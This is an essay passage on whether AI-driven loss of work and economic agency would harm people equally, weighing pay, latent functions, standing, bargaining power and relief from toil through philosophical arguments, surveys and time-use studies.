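# Would Losing Economic Agency to AI Harm Everyone Equally?

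## What economic agency is and what losing it could mean

Economic agency is a person's ability to influence what happens to them and around them by earning, spending, owning, and offering or withholding work. Development economics has a similar idea. Fox and Romero (2016) describe women's economic empowerment as power and agency over earning income, spending or saving it, buying and selling assets, and starting a business. They are concerned with how people gain that power, whereas the worry about artificial intelligence is that people who have economic agency now, mostly because somebody needs their work, might lose it once nobody does.

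Earning is the part of economic agency that most people notice, because a wage pays the rent. Spending also carries influence, because a town whose residents have money gets a bakery and a bus route. Owning covers a house, savings, shares in a company or the company itself. Withholding work means quitting, striking or turning down a bad offer. For people who live on wages, spending, saving and the threat to quit all depend on an employer wanting their work. A landlord or shareholder can lose a job and keep a good deal of economic agency, which is one reason to doubt that the loss would affect everyone equally.

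Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes how this would happen in each area. In the economy, AI replaces labour and people lose their part in economic decisions. In culture, large amounts of AI-generated material change how ideas develop and may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, AI ends up running a state that works effectively but has no real channels for democratic participation. Losing economic agency is the economic part of this process as an individual would experience it.

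### What goes when a job goes

Appiah, in *The Philosophy of Work*, says that a good job currently does four things: it produces goods and services, and it gives people income, sociability and significance. Appiah thinks the hard problem is finding substitutes for all four under new economic conditions. Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, divide the non-monetary benefits into excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition, and show that a job can provide some without the others. Their lonely gravedigger can see that the work matters to society but gets no company, recognition or sense of mastery from it. Their factory workers who make cheap decorations may have a strong community and little else. Understanding what happens when people lose all the benefits of work requires looking at each one separately, because a replacement for one, such as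 a monthly payment, can leave the others missing.

Five parts of economic agency affect who would be harmed by losing it. The most obvious is pay, specifically the part that nothing else would replace.

Besides pay, a job also supplies time structure, social contact, shared purpose, status and regular activity, which are known as the latent functions of work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people who do not work, attributes this list to the social psychologist Marie Jahoda.

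Social standing is the regard that other people have for someone. Jahoda put status among the latent functions, but it is better to count it separately, and only once. Standing depends on what others think of people without jobs, so it could recover if joblessness became ordinary, even though those people's days would still be empty.

Bargaining power is the ability to get things because you can say no. Gheaus and Herzog trace it to exit options. Losing a job is especially hard on a worker with a family, a home and roots in a town, and the employer can use that to lower wages or make the job worse. On a larger scale, *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* treats the withdrawal of work as a veto, because the powerful, however rich or well armed, need other people to keep society going, and those people can refuse. The essay argues that discussions of AI and jobs focus on poverty and meaning and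 neglect this power. Bargaining power is hard to count because it works a bit like insurance. A person can lose it and feel nothing for years, until an employer or a government does something that they could once have resisted.

Toil is the burden of the job itself, and the only item here that people benefit from losing. Cholbi (2022), in *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor*, puts full-time work at 1,500 to 2,500 hours a year, not counting commuting and training, and lists stress, frustration and ailments from repetitive tasks among its harms. Gheaus and Herzog add oppressive hierarchies.

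For one person, then:

change in wellbeing = toil removed − pay not replaced − latent functions not replaced − standing lost − power lost

Economists already write wellbeing as a sum of this sort. In *Tools to Explain Wellbeing*, Layard and De Neve give a version that scores wellbeing out of 10 based on income and unemployment. In their benchmark numbers, a rise of one in the logarithm of income adds 0.3 points, and being unemployed subtracts 0.7 points at the same income. Because the formula uses the logarithm, halving an income lowers the score by about 0.2 points (0.3 × 0.69), whether the income was large or small. By these figures, being unemployed lowers wellbeing more than three times as much as losing half of one's income.

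That 0.7 is a net figure, though, which combines what people lost in latent functions, standing and power with whatever relief they got from leaving toil behind. It is also an average, and those amounts may have differed a lot from person to person.

### Two workers

Marta and Daniel are two invented workers. Marta, 58, picks orders on the night shift in a warehouse, where a scanner times every trip. She has a bad knee, sings in a choir and looks after her grandson on Fridays. Daniel, 41, translates contracts for a law firm. He enjoys the puzzle of it, most of his friends are colleagues, and when strangers ask about him, he tells them what he does. An AI system takes over both jobs in the same month, and a public payment replaces half of each person's income. The pay entries below follow from Layard and De Neve's income figure. All the other numbers are made up, in points on a 0–10 scale.

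| | Marta | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Toil removed | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Pay not replaced | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Latent functions not replaced | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Standing lost | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Power lost | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Change in wellbeing | +0.3 | −1.5 |

The same event leaves Marta better off and Daniel much worse off. Marta's gain is fragile. If her income fell to a tenth of its old level, the pay entry would grow to about 0.7 and she would end up 0.2 points worse off. She would also end up 0.2 points worse off without the choir and the grandson, because her latent functions entry would then match Daniel's. Daniel would be 1.3 points worse off even if all his lost pay were replaced.

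The sum is a simplification, because in practice the losses affect one another. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that when unemployment reduces people's participation in clubs and outings, financial hardship seems to cause much of the reduction. If so, some of what looks like the loss of a latent function is an effect of lost pay, and a good replacement income would reduce both losses.

### Three meanings of unequal harm

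Some people may gain while others lose, as happens with Marta and Daniel. Or everyone may lose, but by different amounts, as would happen if Marta had lost 0.3 points instead of gaining them. A single person may also gain on one item and lose on another, as Marta does when she gets her nights back but can no longer threaten to walk out. Gheaus and Herzog make a related point about jobs today when they argue that inequality in work has several dimensions because work provides several goods.

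Each meaning needs its own kind of evidence. To show that some people gain, researchers have to find a group whose wellbeing rises when the work goes away. Finding a group that loses less than another would support only the claim that everybody loses by different amounts. A single overall score can't show mixed effects within one person's life, because a gain and a loss of the same size cancel out.

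Harm can also be equal on one item and unequal overall. In the table, Marta and Daniel each lose 0.2 points of power, which hardly matters. If they each lost 5 points, that loss would outweigh everything else. Both would be in serious trouble, and the difference between a warehouse and a law firm would matter little.

### What researchers measure

Wellbeing has so far meant a single number, but at least three measures are worth having. The OECD represents mostly rich countries, and its guidance for official statisticians, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), recommends capturing all three where possible.

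Affective wellbeing is how people feel from moment to moment or day to day. In its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), the OECD suggests asking people how happy, worried, calm or sad they felt yesterday, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). Because yesterday may have been unusual for any one person, the OECD advises against using these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. Some researchers use a diary method, in which people reconstruct the previous day episode by episode and rate how they felt during each one.

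Evaluative wellbeing is how people judge their life as a whole. The OECD asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", again on a scale from 0 to 10. The Gallup World Poll, which surveys about a thousand adults a year in nearly every country, uses the Cantril ladder. People imagine a ladder with the worst possible life for them at step 0 and the best possible at step 10, and say where they stand. The two questions give similar results. *The Inequality of Wellbeing*, by Layard and De Neve, reports a correlation of 0.94 between them across countries.

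Eudaimonic wellbeing is the sense that life has purpose and that one is using one's abilities. The OECD asks people to rate, on the same 0–10 scale, how worthwhile they feel the things they do in life are. Psychologists also have longer questionnaires on purpose, autonomy, self-acceptance and personal growth. The OECD warns against asking its question in a context that might make people think about their achievements in one area, such as work. That seems wise, since someone who has just answered questions about being out of a job might well give a lower score.

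Sources define subjective wellbeing slightly differently. The OECD and the Happier Lives Institute's *Converting MHa and SWB to WELLBYs* (2025) include feelings, life evaluation and eudaimonia, while Chan and colleagues treat eudaimonia separately.

Losing a job may not affect all three measures in the same way. Chan and colleagues describe research in which unemployed people felt about as good over an average day as employed people did, apparently because they spent more of it on leisure, but were significantly less satisfied with their lives. A researcher with only mood data might conclude that Daniel was fine. Relief from toil probably shows up mainly in how people feel during the day, and lost purpose in their eudaimonic answers. Lost standing probably affects how people judge their lives. Lost power may not appear in any of the answers until someone takes advantage of people who lack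 it.

Studies of work also use questionnaires with different scales, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely people's scores differ. The SD is the square root of the average squared distance between each person's score and the group's average. Dividing an effect by the SD puts a change on a mental health questionnaire and a change on the Cantril ladder into the same unit.

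Layard and De Neve put the SD of ladder scores within a country at about 2.3 points, on average across countries. An effect of 0.1 SD is therefore about 0.23 points, and the 0.7-point drop for unemployment is about 0.3 SD. If scores followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move someone from the middle of the distribution to below about 62% of people.

An effect in SDs is usually an average over a group, and an average can hide the differences at issue. Marta's gain of 0.3 points and Daniel's loss of 1.5 average to a loss of 0.6 points, or about 0.26 SD. In a table of results, that would look like a moderate harm to both.

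Three views differ on which term of the sum is largest, and on whether that term is large for everybody or only for some. One is that nearly everyone would lose meaning, another is that many people would mainly get relief from toil, and the third is that the main loss is power, whatever people think of their jobs.

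## The case that losing work would cost almost everyone meaning

People who expect nearly everyone to lose meaning without work would dispute Marta's numbers. She may hate the scanner, but she also has colleagues who notice when she doesn't turn up, and she knows that parcels reach people because of her. A monthly payment would cover her rent but wouldn't replace either of these. On this view, she and Daniel would lose much the same thing, and working in a warehouse differs from working in a law firm mainly in how pleasant the hours are.

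Writers of quite different kinds hold some version of the view that losing work would deprive almost everyone of meaning. *Work, Well-Being, and the Prospect of Job Extinction*, a socialist article in Jacobin, says that economic troubles "cost people community and purpose" as well as money. In *Work in the Age of AI*, a commentary for a Harvard research group on democracy, Covit warns about an economy that produces plenty "while stripping citizens of purpose and dignity". *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), a Brookings Institution paper, treats it as a hypothesis to be tested that technological change might hollow out people's sense of meaning in life along with the labour market. Americans also seem to have some sympathy for the view. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they prefer a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income (a regular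 payment to everyone) as the response to job loss.

### Why a payment might not be enough

The philosophical argument starts from the four goods that Gheaus and Herzog identify: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. They also claim that work is "a privileged context" for these goods, so people can't easily get them elsewhere. *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* collects several reasons to agree. Cynthia Estlund calls the workplace the most important site of cooperation and sociability among adults outside the family. Running a bakery together fits Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice, an activity with its own standards of excellence, because the people involved get better at something and learn to appreciate what they make. Paul Gomberg argues that work is the main way to make a contribution that the wider community recognises as one. Marta could pay for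 a baking course, for example, but she couldn't pay to have people depend on her bread. For John Rawls, a lack of opportunity for meaningful work undermines self-respect, so a just society may have to act as an employer of last resort.

Whether cleaners would lose as much as surgeons depends on which of work's goods matters most. Booker T. Washington saw "as much dignity in tilling a field as in writing a poem", and if dignity matters most, the cleaner has as much to lose as the surgeon. The same is true of contribution, since a hospital can't run without either of them. Rawls, however, had in mind the enjoyment of using one's more complex abilities, and most surgeons get more of that from their jobs than most cleaners do. The philosophical case that nearly everyone would lose meaning is therefore stronger than the case that everyone would lose the same amount.

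John Danaher and Sven Nyholm add a worry about people who keep their jobs. An achievement takes effort and skill, and the person has to make a real difference to the result. Suppose Daniel's firm had kept him on to check an AI system's translations. The translated contracts might be better than before, but they would be less his achievement. Danaher and Nyholm call this the achievement gap. Their argument supports the case for work, but Danaher also thinks that the labour market in most developed countries makes work "very bad for many people".

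### What workers want from their jobs

The most direct evidence is a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, reported in *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026). The polling organisation More in Common ran the survey in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. Jacobs is affiliated with DeepMind and the University of Oxford. An AI company has an interest in what governments conclude about AI and jobs, though it isn't obvious which conclusion would suit it.

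Workers rated how important various features of work were to them, on a four-point scale. Jacobs averaged the ratings within four areas and sorted people by their highest average:

- Intrinsic workers (33%) put purpose, learning or contributing to society first.
- Transactional workers (26%) put pay and benefits first.
- Community workers (23%) put belonging and meeting people first.
- Status-driven workers (17%) put status and recognition first.

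These shares hardly changed with income. The intrinsic share was 32% in low-income households, 33% in middle-income households and 34% in high-income households. It varied a little more by occupation, from 38% among professionals to 31% among service and sales workers, with craft workers at 33%.

The 26% probably understates how many people work mainly for money. Of the 6,224 workers Jacobs classified, 2,000 had a tie for their top score, and Jacobs broke ties in favour of whichever top score was rarer in the workforce. Top scores for pay and benefits were the most common, so a person who rated both pay and purpose "very important" counted as intrinsic. Even if every tie had gone to pay, the transactional share would have been at most 58%, leaving at least 42% who put something else first.

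A bigger problem is that the ratings record what people think is important, which their jobs may not provide. FOX 7 Austin's *Fewer than 1 in 5 Americans feel their job has purpose* reports on a Gallup survey of 4,475 US workers from August 2025. Gallup sorted people into strong, moderate and low purpose, so the headline presumably counts only the strong group. Even so, many people seem to want purpose from work without getting much of it, so they would have little of it to lose. However, 81% of Jacobs's respondents were satisfied with their jobs, so most were getting something they liked from work.

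### The offer of a guaranteed income

Ratings cost nothing, so Jacobs also tried to put a price on attachment. Workers saw a series of offers of a guaranteed basic income in return for quitting their job. The first was 60% of their current salary, and the offers rose in steps of 10 percentage points to 120%. Healthcare, pension and other benefits would continue. The reasoning behind this is a formula for the smallest income that would persuade someone to leave:

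T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

M is the salary, N_W is the purpose, community and status a person gets from the job, N_NW is how much of these they would get without it, and α is how much wellbeing an extra unit of money gives them. Suppose a job gives somebody 6 points of wellbeing apart from pay, life without it would give 4, and an extra $1,000 is worth half a point. The 2-point difference is then worth $4,000, so the person would need their salary plus $4,000 a year to leave.

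A slight majority would quit if paid 80% of their salary, about 65% would quit for 90%, and about 75% would quit for full pay. But 20% refused every offer, including 120%. These refusals are the best evidence for the claim that people at every level of society are attached to work. Among low-income workers, 21% refused, compared with 18% of middle-income and 22% of high-income workers. White-collar workers (21%) refused slightly more often than blue-collar workers (17%).

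| Profile | Income at which half would quit | Refused 120% of salary |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 90% of salary | 23% |
| Community | 80% | 17% |
| Transactional | 80% | 14% |
| Status-driven | 70% | 17% |

People may have refused for reasons other than meaning. Someone who expects a promotion, for example, could turn down a payment tied to today's salary because they expect to earn more. Jacobs checked this explanation, and it doesn't fit the responses well. Workers aged 18 to 29, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, asked for the least, and people who felt confident about finding an equally good job also asked for less. Some respondents may also have doubted that a lifelong guarantee would last.

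The results are also less evenly spread than they look. Jacobs grouped people by household income, so a cleaner married to a surgeon counts as well off. The Indian respondents, whom More in Common reached online, were mostly urban graduates in white-collar jobs, and nearly 29% of them refused every offer, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three countries. Intrinsic workers generally wanted more than transactional workers, by about 1.9 percentage points of salary among people who accepted some offer, and by about 5.8 points in a model that allows for those who refused them all. On a $60,000 salary, that is $1,110 to $3,462 a year. But among manual workers and people in elementary occupations, the official category that includes cleaners, the gap was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which counts against the view that almost everyone would lose meaning. The gap did hold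 up in low-income households and in service and sales jobs, so this isn't simply a matter of class.

### What Americans expect

*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), an October poll of US adults by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 70% of workers considered paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, and 64% considered it that important to their personal identity. The highest figure, 81%, was for its importance to their role in their family, which for many of them must partly mean earning money.

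Among all adults in that poll, 65% agreed that people's purpose and dignity will suffer if AI takes some of the meaning out of work. A person could agree without expecting work to become less meaningful, and the statement is about worse jobs, not about having no job. Many respondents did expect worse jobs, since 62% thought most available jobs would be dull and unfulfilling. But only 34% thought that in five years' time AI would make it harder for workers to flourish and live meaningful lives, while 26% thought it would make it easier.

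*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), published in September, reports a May poll that asked people to choose between two statements about AI. By 64% to 36%, respondents chose the statement that AI would replace people in "most tasks" and undermine their sense of purpose and meaning in life over the statement that it would free people from "most routine tasks" and let them find greater purpose. The statements also differ in how much work AI would take over, so someone who wants AI to do the paperwork but fears it will take the whole job could agree with both.

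Both polls are good evidence that Americans are worried, but weaker evidence of what would happen, because respondents were mostly predicting how other people would cope with something that hasn't happened yet.

### Most people would take the money

Under Jacobs's own formula, the survey results fit poorly with the view that almost everyone would lose meaning without work. The formula implies that anyone who would quit for less than their salary expects more purpose, companionship and status without the job than with it. About 65% of respondents would quit for 90% of their salary or less, as would half of the intrinsic workers, who supposedly care most about the work itself. The lowest offer was 60%, so some people might have accepted even less.

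It seems unlikely that two thirds of workers expect to find more meaning at home. A better explanation is that the formula doesn't count toil separately. People may know that they would miss their colleagues and still value sleep, free time and not commuting more. If so, the survey is consistent with nearly everyone losing some meaning, but it suggests that most people expect to be better off overall if they are paid enough. That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the loss of meaning would outweigh everything else.

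Defenders of the view have a good reply, which is that people who leave a particular job aren't necessarily giving up work. Jacobs also asked people what they would do if they lost their job and had a basic income, and they could choose several activities. Among status-driven workers, 55% would look for paid work or start a business, as would 46% each of intrinsic and community workers. Among intrinsic workers, 57% would volunteer or care for others. Jacobs describes the transactional group as effectively retiring because 79% of them chose some form of leisure, but 39% also chose paid work or a business and 46% chose volunteering or care. Many of these people seem to want to leave their present job and do something else useful. Their loss of meaning therefore looks avoidable, as long as they can still find something else useful to do. If AI has taken the other paid jobs too, volunteering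 and care would have to provide that meaning.

People might not do what they told Jacobs they would. Nobody actually had to resign, and Jacobs warns that respondents may exaggerate their attachment to work when the choice has no consequences for them. They could also exaggerate their willingness to quit, since quitting is easy to imagine. Perhaps people would take the money and then discover what they had lost. Jahoda's theory leads one to expect this, because people go to work for the pay and get the latent functions she lists, such as time structure and company, without having asked for them. But if workers are poor judges of what a job gives them, then so are the 20% who refused every offer, and defenders of the view can't rely on one group's answers while dismissing the other's.

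### Whether people have learned to want work

People often come to want what their circumstances allow them to have. Philosophers call this an adapted preference, and it is a reason to be careful about treating enthusiasm for work as evidence of work's value. In a society where adults make their friends at work and ask strangers what they do for a living, a person may value a job because there are few other ways to earn respect. Sceptics have long made this complaint. According to *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor*, Paul Lafargue called the love of work a "delusion" in 1883, and Bertrand Russell thought that venerating work had spoiled people's appreciation of leisure. Present-day sceptics point out that family, friendship, religion and volunteering can also provide recognition, and that play can develop skill.

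Gheaus and Herzog partly concede the point, because one of their reasons for treating the goods of work as a matter of justice is that most people have to earn a living and have little chance to find these goods outside their jobs. That reason would weaken if people had an income without work, because they would have time to find these goods elsewhere.

Some people have found esteem without paid work. Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* gives the example of 18th-century aristocrats, who "certainly did not see work as a source of meaning". They lived in a world of connections, favours and court life. But they also had rank from birth, and some of them governed or fought. Much of their standing came from being above other people, which isn't possible for everyone, so a public payment would give Daniel their free time but not their rank.

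Jacobs found that only 19% of classified workers in Denmark were transactional, against 38% in the United States. This is closer to the opposite of what we would expect if people valued work only because they needed the wage, since a strong safety net like Denmark's should then make them care less about work's other rewards. When people worry less about money, they may notice what else a job provides. Yet Danes and Americans refused the offers at the same rate, 17.9%, so the difference in what they look for in work doesn't make Danes harder to buy out. It also doesn't rule out adaptation, because a Dane who doesn't fear poverty may still live among people who expect every healthy adult to have a job.

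The differences by age fit the adaptation story better. The extra income that intrinsic workers wanted was small and statistically insignificant among people aged 18 to 29, and largest among those aged 55 and over. Jacobs suggests that older workers have had more time to become attached to their work, or have more senior jobs with more freedom. A single survey can't separate the effect of ageing from differences between generations, but if people learn to value what they spend their lives doing, we would expect their attachment to grow over a career.

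Even if that is right, the loss would still hurt. Daniel may have learned to care about translation only because he had to do something for a living, but he is 41 and his friends are at the firm. Though another society might have taught him to care about something else, that doesn't help him in the month he loses his job. The objection does matter for how long the harm would last, because people who grew up without expecting a career might not miss one, while people who lose one halfway through could miss it for the rest of their lives.

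Adaptation can also make people value work too little. Jacobs notes that workers in routine or insecure jobs may adopt a transactional attitude as a defence. A cleaner who cares only about the pay may have given up hoping for more, just as a surgeon who can't imagine retiring may have forgotten how to do anything else. It would be unfair to discount the surgeon's view of work as adaptation but accept the cleaner's. How people act once they no longer need the wage is better evidence in both cases, and some lottery winners keep working.

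## The case that losing work would mostly relieve toil

Most of the workers Jacobs surveyed would quit for less than their full salary. The simplest explanation is that most people do their jobs for the money and would rather be doing something else. On this view Marta is typical, and Daniel, who likes his job, is the exception. Marta picks orders at three in the morning because she is paid to. If she got the money without working, she would sleep at night, rest her knee and see more of her grandson.

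Losing work would mostly relieve toil only if the work is unpleasant and people who lose it still have an income and something better to do with their time.

Lafargue and Russell held versions of this view, but many critics of work have wanted better jobs, not an end to jobs. As *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* recounts, the socialist William Morris rejected the idea "that all labor is good in itself" in 1884 and distinguished useful work from useless toil. A century later, the anarchist Bob Black went further and called for the abolition of work, so that people could live more playfully. More recently, David Frayne studied people in Britain who had cut back on paid work. *What Will We Do in the Post-Work Utopia?* (Pfannebecker and Smith, 2016) describes some of them, including Anne, who left a stressful media job to concentrate on photography, and Matthew, who gave up administrative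 work to study and volunteer for a bird charity. They chose to leave and had some means of support, so they are evidence that relief is possible, but not that it would be common.

### Danaher's case against work

The philosopher John Danaher has developed the argument furthest. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he holds that work is "bad for most people most of the time" and that we should speed up its automation. He defines work as anything people do for economic reward or in the hope of one. That includes an unpaid internship but not housework or raising children, so Marta would keep her Fridays with her grandson if work ended.

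In *The Case Against Work*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, Danaher calls work structurally bad, meaning that everyone in the labour market can act sensibly and still produce a result that harms most workers. For example, a carmaker has good reason to save money by outsourcing its payroll and security, but the people who do those jobs then end up on short contracts with few benefits. Similarly, a student can get ahead by giving up weekends to improve a CV, but the advantage disappears once the other students do the same, and they have all lost their weekends. Danaher thinks work is hard to reform because no single employer or worker can fix such a problem by behaving better.

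Danaher's main complaint is that work limits freedom. Employers can test workers for drugs, search their bags and rearrange their shifts, and quitting doesn't help much if the next employer has the same powers. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Danaher thinks such powers reduce freedom even when unused, because the worker still has to keep the boss happy. Danaher also objects to insecure contracts, to the growing share of income that goes to managers and investors, and to the way work takes over people's thoughts. Danaher is contracted for 37.5 hours a week but feels guilty about time away from the desk.

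These harms fall on different people. A scanner times Marta's movements, but she probably forgets about the warehouse when she gets home. Daniel has more freedom during the day but may lie awake worrying about a clause. Even if Danaher is right about work in general, losing it would relieve Marta and Daniel in different ways and to different degrees.

The argument is also harder to apply to people who like their jobs, as most of Jacobs's respondents did. Danaher (2019) prefers not to call happy workers deluded, and argues in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* that a life without work would be even better. The magazine article adds that they should reject the system anyway, out of concern for others or because they could be its next victims. Those may be good reasons for Daniel to want change, but they don't make losing his job a relief.

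In *The case for work*, Deranty (2024) objects that how work is currently organised is no reason to want a society beyond work. A law against last-minute shift changes would help Marta without taking her job away. Danaher replies that many workers don't know their legal rights or are afraid to use them, and that many employers break the rules. That is a fair point about how difficult reform is, but paying everyone a decent income without work would also be an enormous reform, and AI could take the jobs without anybody having agreed to it.

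### How many jobs are pointless

The anthropologist David Graeber thought that many jobs do no good. If he was right, it would be easier to believe that people could give up their jobs without regret. He defined "bullshit jobs" as those so pointless, unnecessary or harmful that even the people doing them can't justify them, though they have to pretend otherwise. According to *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022), Graeber estimated that these make up between 37% and 60% of all paid work. The lower figure is the share of British workers in a 2015 YouGov poll who said that their job didn't make a meaningful contribution to the world. Graeber got to higher figures partly by adding jobs that support pointless jobs, and partly by counting the time that office workers spend on things like email and wasteful meetings.

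Soffia and colleagues tested the claim using the European Working Conditions Survey, in which people report how often they feel they are doing useful work. Among 29,784 employees in 28 countries in 2015, only 4.8% answered "rarely" or "never", down from 7.2% in 2005. Graeber thought that corporate lawyers and administrators had pointless jobs, while cleaners and refuse collectors knew that theirs mattered. The survey results were roughly the opposite. Among labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport, 15.2% felt that their work was rarely or never useful, compared with 8.1% of cleaners and only 1.3% of legal, social and cultural professionals.

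The gap between 37% and 4.8% is partly due to how the questions were worded. A hairdresser might doubt that haircuts contribute much to the world and still think they are useful to customers. The European measure also counted people who felt useful only "sometimes" as having useful jobs. A stricter cut-off would give a figure higher than 4.8%, but there is little evidence for Graeber's estimates.

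A useful job, such as collecting rubbish, can still be toil. But the survey suggests that most workers have some sense of usefulness to lose, and that those without it are more often in manual jobs. They also seem to be worse off. In Britain, workers who felt their work was useless averaged 49 out of 100 on a standard wellbeing index, compared with 64.5 for the rest, though unhappy people may also be quicker to see their work that way. Soffia and colleagues tentatively blame bad management and toxic workplaces more than the tasks themselves. If they are right, a better manager might help these workers as much as having no job.

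### How people feel while they work

If work is mostly toil, people should feel worse while doing it. Kahneman and colleagues (2004) developed a diary method, the day reconstruction method, that can test this. Respondents list the day's episodes and their times before seeing the later questions, so that those questions don't influence which episodes they include. They then record what they were doing and whom they were with during each episode, and rate their emotions.

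Bryson and MacKerron (2013), in *Are You Happy While You Work?*, summarise what Kahneman's team found among 909 women with jobs. Work ranked second from last for positive feelings, just ahead of commuting, and produced the most negative feelings of any activity. The women rated time with their boss particularly badly and time with other colleagues much better.

People may misremember how they felt yesterday, so Bryson and MacKerron used a phone app called Mappiness, which signals users at random moments. Users rate how happy and how relaxed they feel on separate sliders, then tick what they are doing from a list of 40 activities. Between August 2010 and September 2011, 20,946 people with paid jobs sent in about 1.3 million responses. The figures below compare each person's ratings with their own ratings at other times, in points out of 100, and allow for people doing several things at once.

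| Activity | Happiness | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Making love | +14.2 | +12.3 |
| Sport and exercise | +8.1 | +2.3 |
| Talking and socialising | +6.4 | +5.2 |
| Childcare | +4.1 | +1.5 |
| Watching TV or a film | +2.6 | +5.2 |
| Housework | −0.7 | −2.8 |
| Travelling and commuting | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Working | −5.4 | −9.3 |
| Ill in bed | −20.4 | −14.5 |

Only being ill in bed ranked below working for happiness, but that low rank doesn't mean people were miserable at work. In a simpler comparison, the same workers averaged about 69 out of 100 for happiness when they weren't working and about 61 when they were, which is still in the upper half of the scale.

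The drop in happiness was about twice as large at a workplace as at home, and it disappeared when people chatted while they worked. When Bryson and MacKerron compared moments when people were equally relaxed, the difference in happiness shrank from about 8 points to 0.8. They conclude from the remaining difference that people do need to be paid to work. The same result could equally mean that a calm job would be nearly as pleasant as time off. These data can't settle which reading is right, because happiness and relaxation rise and fall together so closely.

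Mappiness users were young and well off, with household incomes about twice the British norm. Bryson and MacKerron expect that work would look even worse in the general population, whose jobs are less good on average. But their own figures give some reason for doubt, because happiness dropped about 3 points less at work for users in the two lowest income bands than for those in the middle band. Perhaps the lower-income users valued the money more, or enjoyed their time off less. Either way, the poorest workers would not necessarily feel the most relief.

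### Why a day without a job can be just as pleasant

People may not have better days without work, even though work is unpleasant, because losing a job could make the rest of the day worse too. *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues, 2009; published in the Economic Journal in 2010) used the day reconstruction method to compare 366 full-time employees in Berlin and Magdeburg with 348 people who had been out of work for at least a year. The employed rated their lives as a whole at an average of 7.1 out of 10, and the unemployed at 4.6.

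For feelings, Knabe and colleagues took each person's average rating for positive emotions during an activity, subtracted the average for negative ones, and weighted the result by time:

average feeling over the day = sum of (share of waking time × net feeling during each activity)

The employed scored 4.23 and the unemployed 4.24.

The scores were so close because two differences nearly cancelled out. The unemployed felt worse during nearly every activity, with childcare the main exception. They scored meals at 5.0, against 6.2 for the employed, and television at 4.4, against 5.3. Knabe and colleagues call this the saddening effect, and it lowered the average for the unemployed by 0.45. But the employed averaged almost six hours of work a day, including days off, and work had the lowest score of anything they did, at 2.7. The unemployed spent 1 hour 42 minutes a day socialising, compared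 with 53 minutes for the employed, watched about an hour more television and did twice as much housework. On balance they spent their time on more pleasant activities, and this time-composition effect raised their average by 0.46.

Suppose a clerk is awake for 16 hours a day and then loses the job. The hours and ratings here are invented.

| Activity | Hours with job | Rating with job | Hours without | Rating without |
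|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 8 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Chores | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Leisure | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Average over the day | | 4.1 | | 4.1 |

The two effects can be calculated separately. If the clerk's ratings for chores and leisure each drop by one point and the hours stay the same, the average falls by 0.5. The eight hours of work are then reassigned. Four go to chores, which the clerk now rates at 3, the same as work, so the average doesn't change. The other four go to leisure, now rated at 5, for a gain of 2 points an hour. That gain totals 8 points, or 0.5 when averaged over 16 hours, which brings the clerk's average back to 4.1.

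The result depends heavily on how bad the job was. If the clerk had rated work at 5, as Daniel might, the average with the job would have been 5.1, and losing it would have made the days a full point worse, whereas a rating of 1 would have made them a full point better after the loss. Knabe and colleagues' equal averages could easily include both people whose days would be worse without work and people whose days would be better.

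The results for Sundays support this explanation. Few of the employed were at work, so the unemployed had no advantage in how they spent their time, and the employed felt better, scoring 5.6 compared with 4.7 for the unemployed. On weekdays, the unemployed felt very slightly better.

Other studies agree more about how people use their time than about how they feel. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* (Song, 2018) reports that Krueger and Mueller found unemployed people in New Jersey to be sadder over the whole day than people with jobs. Krueger and Mueller suggest that the results may differ because Knabe and colleagues did not measure sadness. Knabe and colleagues asked about feeling dull, anxious, stressed and frustrated. Work causes plenty of stress, and we would expect losing it to cause sadness, so leaving sadness out may have made the unemployed look better off than they were.

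In Britain, *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2021) again found that work was one of the least enjoyable parts of the day and that the unemployed spent more time on things they liked. It found no clear sign of a saddening effect, although the working-paper version had reported that the unemployed enjoyed most activities less.

Song's own study covered Americans who had lost jobs through layoffs or closures in the previous few years. The men rated their lives lower than other men did but felt about the same from day to day. The women rated their lives about the same as other women did but felt worse, with more pain and sadness. Most of them were working again, so they hadn't gained much free time, but the results suggest that pleasant days and low life satisfaction don't always go together after a job loss.

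### Whether pleasant hours make a good life

One objection is that a good life is more than a series of pleasant hours. The unemployed Germans had pleasant hours and still rated their lives 2.5 points lower. In Knabe and colleagues' data, employed people also gave childcare a score of 4.0, well below television, but this doesn't show that parents would be better off without their children. People put up with tedium for things they care about, and a job can be one of them. Low ratings during working hours are good evidence of toil, but they don't measure what else people would lose along with the job.

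Defenders of the toil view can reply that the life satisfaction question makes joblessness seem more important than it is. Hoang and Knabe, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, say that most unemployed people seem able to enjoy their days but suffer when they reflect on their lives, because that reminds them that they have no job. That may be so, but people's considered judgments of their lives should count as well as their daily enjoyment, even if they rarely make them.

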